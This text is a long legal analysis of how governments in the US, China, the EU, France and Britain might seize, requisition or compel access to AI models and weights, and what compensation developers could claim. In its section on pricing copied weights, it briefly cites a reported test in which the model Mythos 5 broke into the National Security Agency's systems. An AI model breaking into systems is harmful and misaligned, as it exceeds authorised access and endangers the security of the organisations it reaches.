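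Despite the threat, Amodei publicly refused on February 26. That day the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, repeated the deadline but mentioned only termination and a supply chain designation. AP took this as a sign that officials were backing away from the Act. The officials did not explain why. Excluding Anthropic was easier than compelling it, because exclusion required nothing from the company's engineers, but it could not give the Pentagon the unrestricted model that Hegseth had demanded.

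## Seizure, other emergency powers and compensation for property

A government that cannot order a developer to supply its model might try to take the model instead. In the United States, a president needs legal authority to seize private property, and the government must pay for what it takes. These requirements are separate, so an offer to pay does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful.

### The steel seizure of 1952

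In late 1951, the American steel companies and their workers' union could not agree on a new contract. With a strike due on April 9, 1952, and American troops fighting in Korea, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government. The companies could still pay dividends, but the Secretary could set the terms of employment.

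The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to issue such an order had to come from a statute or the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. The government called the seizure procedure then in the Defense Production Act "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also rejected the argument that a commander in chief with troops abroad could take factories at home to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

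Courts have since relied most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. The president acts with Congress's express or implied authorisation. His power is then at its greatest, and a challenger has a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. This is a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
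3. The president acts against Congress's express or implied will. A court can uphold him only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided its own procedures for seizing industrial property and Truman had followed none of them.

### Jackson's test applied to model weights

Suppose a president sent federal agents to copy the weights from a developer's servers and cited no statute. The government could argue that Congress has never passed a law about seizing model weights, so the order falls in the zone of twilight. It could add that Truman was intervening in a labour dispute, whereas this president wanted equipment for his own forces. It could also argue that Congress did not forbid requisitions when it let the president's general requisition power lapse in 1953.

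The developer would have the better argument. Federal laws still allow the government to seize factories and communications facilities, but each sets conditions. Jackson treated laws of this kind as proof that Congress had already regulated the seizure of private property. He also wrote that the military may not, without legal support, seize property because it is "important or even essential" to the armed forces.

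Two other justices in the majority left some room for presidential action in a true emergency. Harold Burton did not decide what a president could do about an imminent invasion. Tom Clark thought the president had extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress had set no procedure for dealing with it. A president who needed one particular model to stop an attack already under way might persuade a court on that basis. Hegseth's disagreement with Anthropic over two contract terms involved no such emergency.

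Justice William Douglas also argued that only Congress can authorise a seizure, because the government must pay for what it seizes and only Congress can raise the money. His argument is a little weaker now because Congress later created a standing fund to pay court judgments against the government. But that fund does not show that Congress wanted the president to incur such debts.

The steel companies got their mills back 55 days after Truman's order. The government kept possession for much of that time because an appeals court had suspended the trial judge's injunction. An AI developer whose model was seized would recover much less by winning in court, because officials could copy the weights in the first few hours and study them for eight weeks. To prevent this, the developer would need a judge to act before the copying began.

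### Seizing a plant under the Selective Service Act

A president with a statute behind him would be in the strongest of Jackson's positions. The most promising one is an old provision of the military draft law, 50 U.S.C. § 3816, which requires neither a war nor a declared emergency. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*, a seizure takes four steps:

1. The president determines that national security requires prompt delivery of "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces.
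2. An agency places an order with a company whose plant, mine or other facility makes such articles or could readily convert to making them. If the order is worth more than $25 million, the president must first notify the Armed Services Committees and wait for 60 days of congressional session.
3. The company must fill the order on time and give it whatever priority the president sets. An executive who wilfully refuses commits a felony and faces up to three years in prison.
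4. If the company "refuses or fails" to deliver, the president may take immediate possession of its facility and have an agency run it to produce the goods.

The statute also lets either house of Congress block an order above $25 million during the waiting period. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot overrule the executive in this way, so probably only the notice and waiting requirements still bind the president.

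Clark pointed out that earlier laws allowed seizure only when a producer refused. Because this one uses the word "fails", an AI developer might lose its facility even if it honestly tried to train a model to the Pentagon's specification and could not.

But the provision is hard to apply to AI models. It covers articles and materials but, unlike the Defense Production Act, not services, so at most it reaches a finished copy of a model, not a model the developer hosts. To obtain a copy this way, the government would have to show that Congress had authorised the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, which would be easier for a special military edition than for a general model that civilian agencies also use.

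The government might also gain little from a seizure, because the statute covers a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order, and developers often rent their computers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes, for example, that Amazon provides computing for Anthropic. If the government seized Anthropic's offices, it would get some office equipment, but Amazon would still own its data centres and could argue that it had not refused any order.

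Even if the weights were on a server in the seized building, the government would have trouble justifying a permanent copy. Congress provided for "rental" of the plant, which suggests that the owner eventually gets it back. The government would also have trouble keeping the staff. Truman could count on steelworkers to work once they had a pay deal, but AI researchers who objected to the seizure could resign.

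### Powers that depend on war

A second plant-seizure law, 10 U.S.C. § 4882, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* then allows the president to order necessary products from a company and seize its plant if it refuses to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". Congress did not limit these purchases to articles for exclusively military use or require notice to its committees. A government at war could therefore use this law more easily than the Selective Service provision, but the same doubts about services, rented computers and permanent copies would remain.

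The Communications Act of 1934 gives the president further wartime powers (47 U.S.C. § 606). Several are sweeping, as JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) notes, but the conditions for using them differ by type of facility. The president can authorise an agency to use or control radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. For wire facilities, which would include the cables and switches that carry internet traffic, he must proclaim a state or threat of war. His control of them must end within six months after the war or threat ends.

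In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, the Justice Department (1941) advised that the president could take over radio stations under the emergency provision. No comparable history supports taking over a company because its product reaches customers through the internet.

The government could try to treat a data centre that sends a model's answers to customers as a wire facility, because the Act's definition of wire communication includes facilities and services "incidental" to transmission. The developer could reply that it writes the message and someone else carries it, just as a newspaper office does not become part of the telephone network when it files stories by phone. This reply is convincing, since almost every modern business would otherwise be a communications facility. The government would find the statute more useful for controlling the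 networks between a developer and its customers, which could cut the developer off but would not give the Pentagon a model.

### Foreign interests and emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the usual legal basis for American sanctions. To use it, the president must declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* then allows him to "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property, but only if a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest" in it.

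A California company's refusal to sell to the Pentagon is not a foreign threat, but a president could declare an emergency over another country's progress in AI and describe the company's model as part of the response. The president would still need a foreign interest in the model. If a foreign investment fund owned 3 per cent of the developer's shares, the government could argue that the fund had such an interest. Shareholders do not normally own a company's assets, but courts have interpreted "any interest" broadly in sanctions cases. A foreign customer's subscription would be a weaker basis, because it gives the customer answers from the model but no rights in the weights.

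The structure of the Act is a bigger problem for the government. A separate clause on confiscation lets the president take ownership of property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign persons, organisations or countries that he finds took part. If the general power to "direct and compel" already let him permanently take an American company's property, Congress would hardly have needed that clause or its limits.

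The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which ended Trump's emergency tariffs, makes a broad reading of the Act even harder to defend. According to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts stressed that tariffs do not appear in the Act's list of powers, and suggested that courts should be sceptical when officials rely on claimed emergencies to exercise powers reserved for Congress. The government has a stronger textual argument for AI models than it had for tariffs, because the list includes "compel" and "use". Those words might support a temporary order about how a company with real foreign ownership uses a model, but they do not support a permanent seizure from Americans.

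Export controls have similar limits, since they only let the government stop a company from sharing a model with others and do not entitle an agency to a copy. Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on them for its June order against Anthropic. He thinks the rules, which cover "technology" as well as goods, apply most clearly to model weights. He is less sure that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers.

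### The All Writs Act and the Apple cases

The All Writs Act of 1789 authorizes only court orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to a court's work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". The FBI tried to use it against Apple in disputes over two iPhones, where investigators had search warrants but could not get past the passcodes.

After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the protections on an attacker's phone. HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case* reproduces the government's argument, which rested on *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld an order making a phone company help the FBI record the numbers dialled from two lines. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the investigation,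 how great a burden the order placed on it, and whether the FBI needed its help.

The phone in New York belonged to a suspect in a drug case and ran older software, so Apple could have extracted data without building anything new. Magistrate Judge Orenstein (2016) still refused to issue the order in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016) explains that he thought making Apple work for the government against its will was not agreeable to the principles of law. EPIC's *NY District Court Denies Government Demand to Unlock iPhone* (2016) quotes his objection that the government's reading "produces absurd results in application".

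The government asked a higher judge to overrule the first judge. Apple (2016) replied that Congress had already decided by statute when companies must help investigators access communications, so courts could not invent further duties. Apple also denied that the government had shown any need for its help. No appeals court ruled on these arguments, because investigators got into both phones by other means and dropped the cases.

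Whichever side was right about Apple, the Act would be of little use to the Pentagon. A court can issue such an order only to support a case or warrant before it, and an agency that wants a model for general use has neither. The Act is more useful to the police, who might use a valid warrant to ask a court to make a developer retrieve a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. That would resemble the phone company's task. An order to retrain the model to report suspicious users would be much closer to the San Bernardino demand, and harder to defend because it would affect people not named in any warrant.

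### What a developer owns

If the government does find authority for a seizure, the dispute turns to money, and the developer must identify the property it has lost. A model involves several kinds:

| Property | What it covers in an AI company | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Code and documents that people wrote | Probably not the weights |
| Patents | Specific inventions, such as a chip design or a defined training technique | Excludes abstract ideas, which may include a new algorithm |
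| Trade secrets | Weights, choice of data and training methods | Ends when the secret becomes public |
| Contract rights | Licence fees, usage policies and reserved computing capacity | The government may disrupt a contract without taking it over |
| Physical copies | The disks and servers that hold the weights | Often belong to a cloud provider |

Model weights are a developer's most valuable asset, but copyright requires a human author. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, reasons that weights lack one because they result from a mathematical training process. Trade secret protection is more fragile than copyright, but Musser concludes that it is often the only protection for what AI companies have made.

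When the government seizes property, it may not have to compensate people who had contracts to buy or use it. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel at a low price, and the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court denied the buyer compensation because the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract. If an agency took over a developer's computing capacity for a year, a hospital that had reserved some of it could lose the service and receive nothing from the government.

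### When the government has to pay

The main precedent on trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to get its pesticides approved, and the agency could use the data to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Whether the agency's use of the data was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so using data submitted in that period to assess competitors' products could be a taking. From 1978 companies had notice in the law of how the agency would use their data, and a company that submitted it anyway had no reasonable expectation of secrecy.

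Suppose a developer gave government testers a copy of its weights under a promise that they would use it only for safety tests, and the Pentagon then used the copy for intelligence analysis. The developer's position would resemble Monsanto's between 1972 and 1978, and it would have a strong claim for compensation. It would have almost no claim if the agreement had allowed any government use. The confidentiality terms of a voluntary test are therefore important to a developer that may later want compensation.

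*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) supports a claim for compensation by an owner who never agreed to hand over property. A programme to support raisin prices required growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 per cent in one year. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it physically takes personal property, just as when it takes land. It also rejected the argument that growers had accepted the rule by choosing to sell raisins, because selling them is not a special government benefit.

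Horne clearly covers a server that agents carry out of a building. It less clearly covers a copy made over a network, because the growers lost their raisins, while the developer would still have its weights. The developer's best reply is Monsanto, in which the Court treated the right to exclude others as central to a trade secret. A forced copy takes away that right even if the developer keeps every disk. Horne's second point also helps a developer, because it would make it hard for the government to defend a rule that every company must deposit its weights with the Pentagon before selling a model to the public.

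The law is less settled on public disclosure. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients. One judge thought disclosure was automatically a taking because it destroyed the secret's whole value. The other applied the three-part test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York* (1978), which looks at the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. If the Pentagon took a model's weights, a court would probably see less harm than in *Philip Morris*, because the Pentagon would want to keep them secret, but a more direct appropriation.

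Musser also notes that the government sometimes owes nothing for property it takes in an emergency. This exception mostly covers property the government destroys. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Army had blown up oil facilities in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese. The owners received no compensation for the facilities, but the Army did pay for the fuel it had used. An agency might rely on *Caltex* if it deleted a developer's weights to stop an enemy from stealing them, but it could not if it wanted to use the weights.

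Patents and copyrights have a separate procedure under 28 U.S.C. § 1498. An owner whose patented invention or copyrighted work the government uses without permission can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation", but cannot get an order to stop the use. The same rule covers use by a contractor acting with the government's authorisation. The statute does not mention trade secrets, and it does not entitle an agency to enter a building and copy anything, so it helps the government only when it already has what it wants to use.

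That is already the case for models on classified networks. If the Pentagon ignored the usage policy on a copy it held, the developer could claim breach of contract and infringement of any copyright or patent involved. Either claim would normally win the developer money rather than an order to stop. It would therefore be much harder legally for the Pentagon to seize a new model than to misuse one it already has.

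The remedies a developer can seek also depend on whether a statute authorises the seizure. The U.S. Supreme Court held in Monsanto that owners cannot get an injunction against a taking that the law authorises if they can sue for compensation afterwards. In the steel case, the Court upheld an injunction, partly because earlier decisions cast doubt on whether owners could recover money for an unlawful seizure. A developer would therefore first argue that the government had no authority, and seek compensation only if that argument failed.

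### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a market value of $100 billion. Its main model will remain competitive for another 18 months and earn $3 billion in profit from private customers in that time. A customer as large as the Pentagon would pay $200 million a year to use it. If a competitor got the weights, the developer's profit from private customers would fall to $500 million, a loss of $2.5 billion. These figures are hypothetical.

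| What the government takes | Calculation | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| A forced licence for one year | One year's fee | $200 million |
| A copy of the weights that stays secret | $200 million × 1.5 years | $300 million |
| A copy with a 10 per cent risk of a leak, priced in advance | $300 million + 10% of $2.5 billion | $550 million |
| A copy that leaks at once | $300 million + $2.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
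| The whole company for one year | $5 billion in rent + $3 billion for customers lost for good | $8 billion |
| The whole company permanently | Market value | $100 billion |

The forced licence is the easiest to price, because other customers' contracts show what access costs. The developer might argue that access without a usage policy is worth more, and could prove it if it had ever charged extra for looser terms. It would probably get no compensation for losing private customers who left in protest at the military's use of the model, since courts usually exclude such indirect losses.

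The figure for a one-year takeover is based on *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company had no other plant to serve its customers from. The government offered rent for the building and machines. The Supreme Court held that the company could also claim compensation for its "trade routes", meaning the customer base it had built up and could have sold. An AI company whose business customers moved to a rival during a government takeover could make the same claim.

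A company's share price offers a starting point for setting compensation for a permanent takeover, but the threat of seizure can itself lower that price. Suppose a company's shares were worth $100 billion in total before a president announced a plan to take it over, then lost a fifth of their value. The company would argue for $100 billion, and the government might offer $80 billion. Courts generally try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own project, but they would have to separate that effect from everything else that moved the share price.

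The government must still pay if it takes only part of a company. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI companies, arguing that AI grew out of humanity's collective knowledge. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this would violate the Takings Clause. At the example's prices, half the shares would cost $50 billion. The public's contribution to a technology may be a reason to tax the companies that profit from it, but it does not give the government title to their shares.

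### Why a copy is hard to price

The example gives four figures, from $200 million to $2.8 billion, for what might be the same model weights. When the government takes a lorry, the owner no longer has it, and similar ones are for sale. The owner of copied weights can keep selling the model, so the loss lies mainly in what other people might later do with the copy.

The government would argue that it can keep the model secret and so owes no more than a licence fee. The developer would argue that each additional copy gives thieves another target, and could cite the reported test in which Mythos 5 broke into the National Security Agency's systems. A court could price the risk of a leak in advance, as in the third row of the table, but nobody has reliable data on how often classified copies of frontier models leak, so the table's 10 per cent could as easily be 1 per cent or 40 per cent.

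Waiting to see whether a leak happens would not solve this. If a foreign spy stole the government's copy two years later, the government could argue that the spy had destroyed the secret and that careless storage is not a taking. The developer also normally has six years to sue the federal government over a taking. It would therefore want the court to count the risk of a leak at the start, when the evidence for that risk is weakest.

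Other facts would lower the price. Competitors can already train a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation, so secrecy only partly protects a public model. Models also age quickly. But 18-month-old weights that would be worth little to a customer might still reveal how the developer trains its models, and that knowledge could be worth more than the model itself.

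Neither side could rely on the cost of training. Copying a model that cost $2 billion to train would save the government a great deal of money, but courts measure compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The developer would not have lost its $2 billion investment if it could still profit from the model.

Compensation would also not account for a developer's objections on principle, which were what Anthropic cared about in its dispute with the Pentagon. In Kimball Laundry, the Supreme Court limited compensation to value that an owner could transfer to someone else, and excluded personal attachment to the property. A developer that refused on principle to let its model profile Americans would therefore receive the same amount as one that would have sold that use at the market price.

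## Compulsory access in China, the European Union and Britain

The Defense Production Act lets an American president require companies to prioritise defence orders, but it probably does not let the president take a developer's model weights. Some other governments have broader formal powers.

| Power | What officials can order | Who decides | What the company receives | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
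| China: mobilisation law | Priority supply, military production, temporary or permanent seizure | The national legislature's Standing Committee; local governments carry out seizures | "Fair and reasonable" compensation | Courts, in theory, for a seizure but not for the mobilisation |
| China: intelligence and data laws | Assistance and data | Security agencies | Some losses under the intelligence law; nothing specified under the data law | Mainly higher officials |
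| EU: emergency law | Priority for goods, if the company agrees | The Commission, after the Council declares an emergency | The price of the order it accepts | EU courts |
| EU: AI Act | Documents, and access to a model for evaluation | The Commission | Nothing | EU courts |
| France: requisition | People, goods and services | The Council of Ministers | Direct material losses | The Conseil d'État |
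| Britain: emergency regulations | Almost anything needed, including confiscation | Ministers, through the monarch | Whatever the regulations provide | Parliament and the courts |
| Britain: technical capability notice | A means of handing over customers' data | The Home Secretary, with a judge's approval | A contribution to costs | A special tribunal |

### China's mobilisation law

China revised its National Defense Mobilization Law on August 28, 2026, for the first time since 2010, and the new version took effect on October 1. The official definition of mobilisation includes steps to "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Legislators also added a commitment to build such capabilities in "emerging fields".

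Most of the compulsory powers apply only after a decision to mobilise. Under the official text in 法治日报's *中华人民共和国国防动员法* (2026), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress makes that decision and the president issues the order. If a direct threat requires an immediate response, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act first and then report to the Standing Committee.

A threat to China's "development interests" can now justify mobilisation. Kwiatkowski, in *China's New Mobilisation Law Learns From Russia*, warns that this undefined term could cover foreign sanctions or export controls. The Institute for the Study of War, in *China Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), expects that Beijing could use the law short of war, including to mobilise civilian AI companies. The wording supports both readings because the Standing Committee can act on a threat alone, before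 any attack.

After mobilisation, companies that supply technology, data or software for military production must serve that production first, much as they would under an American priority order. Companies with mobilisation tasks must also switch to military production if their task requires it. A Chinese developer with such a task would therefore have a weaker argument against retraining its model for the army than an American developer would.

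If stockpiles cannot meet the need in time, governments down to county level may seize civilian resources. The 2010 law allowed only requisition, which is temporary. The new law also allows expropriation, which Kwiatkowski says lets the state keep what it takes. He finds no exception for foreign companies.

It is unclear whether the resources that officials can seize include model weights. The April draft, published as NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), defined these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials", which covers a server. Elsewhere, the law lists technology, data and software separately from materials, which suggests that "materials" does not include them. But officials who seized a server holding the weights would obtain them anyway.

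Compensation for a copied model could be very small. An older statute, the *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020, English text from China Daily), provides for "fair and reasonable" compensation for "direct economic losses" from a seizure. A developer that still had its own copy might have no direct loss, and officials could treat customers it lost later as an indirect loss.

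China's Administrative Litigation Law lets companies sue over seizures and compensation but excludes acts of state such as national defence decisions. In theory, a developer could therefore challenge a county government's seizure, but not the mobilisation behind it. It would have little reason to expect an independent ruling. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* notes that Chinese courts are not meaningfully independent of the Communist Party.

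Asked about Taiwanese companies' assets and technology, a spokeswoman for Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office said that seizures have clear legal conditions and procedures and that the state protects participants' lawful rights, according to 联合早报's *大陆修订国防动员法引台商资产疑问 国台办：会保障合法权益*. That protection depends on how officials and courts apply the procedures.

Some duties apply in peacetime. Companies with mobilisation tasks must stockpile the technology, data and software they would need, and hold regular exercises. When officials survey companies about their mobilisation potential, the companies must supply truthful and complete information. Legal experts interviewed in 佟 (2026), *专家解读新修订的国防动员法*, describe this survey duty as new. President Biden's 2023 order also required AI developers to report information in peacetime, but China's surveys feed directly into plans for using companies in a war.

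### China's intelligence and data laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 applies without a mobilisation and obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* also describes this duty. The law does not list what an intelligence agency may ask for, so an agency could argue that "support" includes giving it access to a model or helping it adapt one. The agency does not need a court's approval, and a company that objects can complain only to higher or supervisory authorities.

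The Data Security Law of 2021 is more specific. Police and state security agencies may obtain data that they need to protect national security or investigate crimes, after a "strict" internal approval procedure, and companies must cooperate or face fines. The law defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which literally includes model weights. But legislators seem to have intended this power for investigations, and using it to equip an army with a model would stretch its purpose.

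China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. According to CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), the most notable changes concern state support for AI, including its use in cybersecurity. These changes do not give the state a new power to take models.

### What is known of Chinese practice

Chinese regulators have some routine access. Rules from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to explain their training data and algorithms during inspections and to give technical help.

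There is much less evidence that the military or the intelligence agencies have compelled a developer to hand over a model. Hoffman argues in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that Chinese law treats models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilise. She makes a good case that Moonshot is legally exposed to mobilisation, but does not describe any order to the company. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, had "willingly" supported military and intelligence operations. If so, this was cooperation rather than compulsion, although a company that knows it cannot refuse may cooperate before anyone orders it to.

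The state may also have little need to compel access, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which the army can download. Duffy counts five major Chinese releases in one month of early 2026 in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, most of them easy to adapt and available worldwide. Compulsory powers matter more for unreleased models, computing capacity and engineers' time.

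Broad powers do not guarantee useful results. Domino Theory cites Chinese researchers who estimated that China's drone industry, the largest in the world, could meet only 60 per cent of wartime needs. The shortfall arose mostly because civilian companies were difficult to organise for military work. AI developers might be even harder to organise, because officials can count drones more easily than they can judge whether a research team is doing its best.

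### Priority orders in the European Union

The EU passed the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act in 2024, after shortages and border closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. It has applied since May 29, 2026. National governments, meeting in the Council, must first declare an emergency. If there are serious shortages of goods needed in the crisis, the European Commission may then ask a company to produce or supply them ahead of its other work.

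A company that receives this request may decline it, unlike one that receives an American priority order. If it accepts, it must fulfil the request before its other orders or risk a fine, and the law protects it from liability to customers whose orders it delays as a result. The request covers goods, so it does not clearly apply to a model that a developer hosts as a service.

The European Chips Act of 2023 is stricter but covers fewer companies. In a semiconductor crisis, the Commission may require certain chipmakers to accept and prioritise orders for critical sectors at a fair and reasonable price. These are mainly companies that sought a special legal status for their factories, or took public money on the condition that they could be required to accept such orders. The Commission could use the power to get chips for a hospital system or a power grid, but not to make an AI developer supply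 a model.

### Regulators' access under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission direct access to general-purpose models. The developers' duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. An inspection can go through three stages:

1. The Commission demands documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the EU, it may evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
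3. The developer must give access through an application programming interface (the connection that software uses to send a model requests) or by other technical means, "including source code".

A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel or change it. The Act doesn't mention handing over weights. The Commission might argue that "other technical means" covers weights, but it would have to explain why testers could not do their work on the developer's computers.

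This power lets the Commission inspect a model, but not use it or lend it to an army. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not settle a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon.

### Why defence stays with national governments

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a state depart from ordinary market rules to protect essential security interests connected with arms production. The EU can therefore fund defence companies and coordinate supplies, but it has no general power to commandeer a developer for a member's armed forces. Its European Defence Industry Programme, adopted in December 2025, includes rules for shortages of defence products, but governments in the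 Council have to activate them.

EU law can still apply when a national government cites security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain, then still a member, required telecoms companies to pass bulk data to its intelligence agencies. A developer could invoke the ruling if a government made it hand over users' conversations. The ruling would help the developer less if the government wanted only the model.

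France has one of the broadest national requisition powers. It rewrote its requisition law in 2023, and the Council of Ministers may now requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the life of the nation. The power also covers threats that trigger France's international defence commitments. A separate provision lets the government make defence suppliers prioritise military contracts.

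Suppose France needed a domestic developer's model for air defence and the company refused. A requisition could cover the servers, the hosted service and the engineers, whereas the US Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts. Because French law covers services in general, the government would have a better textual argument for ordering a retrained model than it would under the US Act. The developer could ask the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, for an urgent suspension of the decree. If another supplier was available, the developer would probably argue that the decree was disproportionate. Compensation covers direct, material and certain losses, so the company could not expect to recover all the profit it might have made.

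French officials do use requisitions. In 2022 they used them under a different statute to order some striking fuel depot workers back to work. The government has so far preferred to buy AI rather than requisition it, and its armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral.

### Emergency regulations in Britain

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make temporary law by regulation in an emergency. Emergencies include war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security, and events that threaten serious damage to human welfare. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister may make them if going through the monarch would cause serious delay.

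The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including requisitioning or confiscating property "with or without compensation". A minister could therefore try to take a copy of a model's weights from a British data centre. The minister would have to show that the step was necessary, urgent and proportionate, and that existing laws were too slow or ineffective. A disagreement over contract terms would not by itself meet those conditions.

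Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Courts can also strike them down under the Human Rights Act, which protects property. European case law normally requires a state to pay an amount reasonably related to the value of what it takes, so ministers would need exceptional reasons to pay nothing, even where the 2004 Act allows it.

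In Britain, Parliament can also overrule a court on compensation. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1965), the House of Lords held that the Crown owed payment for oil installations that British forces had destroyed in Burma ahead of the Japanese advance. The US Supreme Court had refused compensation on similar facts in *Caltex*. Parliament then passed the War Damage Act 1965, which retrospectively cancelled the right to payment.

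No government has used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health laws and a new Act. The government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review proposed a Defence Readiness Bill with reserve powers to mobilise industry, which suggests that ministers thought their existing powers were insufficient for a war. In peacetime, Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement.

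### Secret notices and the Apple dispute

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies in peacetime and is used mostly in secret. It lets the Home Secretary give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires the company to maintain a means of helping with surveillance warrants. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that it applied itself. A Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve the notice. The company may ask for a review and receives a contribution to its costs, but it needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

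In January 2025 the Home Office reportedly gave Apple such a notice, demanding access to the encrypted cloud backups of users worldwide. Apple could not read those backups, because only the users held the keys. It withdrew the feature, Advanced Data Protection, from British customers in February rather than build a way in, and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. In April the tribunal refused the Home Office's request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret.

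American officials objected that the notice would expose their own citizens' data. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new notice limited to British users.

An AI developer could receive a similar notice if its chatbot counts as a telecommunications service, which the Act defines broadly. The notice might require the developer to keep a way of retrieving a suspect's conversations. The notice would not entitle an agency to the weights or to a model for military planning, because notices exist to support warrants for communications and data. It would also be secret, so a company that answered it in public, as Amodei answered Hegseth's ultimatum, would be breaking the law.

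Apple's withdrawal also shows the limits of such a notice. If a company removes a feature rather than weaken it, citizens can lose security without the government gaining any new access to the data it wanted. Britain's leverage over a foreign developer depends on how much the developer values its British customers.

### Allies that depend on American models

Most allies of the United States cannot compel the best American developers to do much, because the weights, the engineers and most of the computers are outside their territory but within reach of the US government. For example, if a British ministry used an American company's hosted model to plan military supplies and computing capacity ran short, a US priority order could put the Pentagon's work first. The Defense Production Act would then protect the developer from a damages claim in American courts. An export control could stop the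 service altogether.

Allied customers had a similar experience in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though their governments had no dispute with the company. A contract promising uninterrupted service would not have let Anthropic ignore the order.

An earlier warning came from another industry in March 2025, when the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images from Maxar, an American company, during a wider pause in intelligence sharing. Ukraine received the images through a US government programme, so officials could cut off access without compelling Maxar to break a contract of its own.

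Allies have some protection. The Pentagon can support a priority rating for an ally's order. It also has security of supply arrangements with Britain and several other governments, in which each side agrees to help the other get defence goods on time. But these arrangements are not binding, and American officials would decide whose order came first if both countries needed the same computers.

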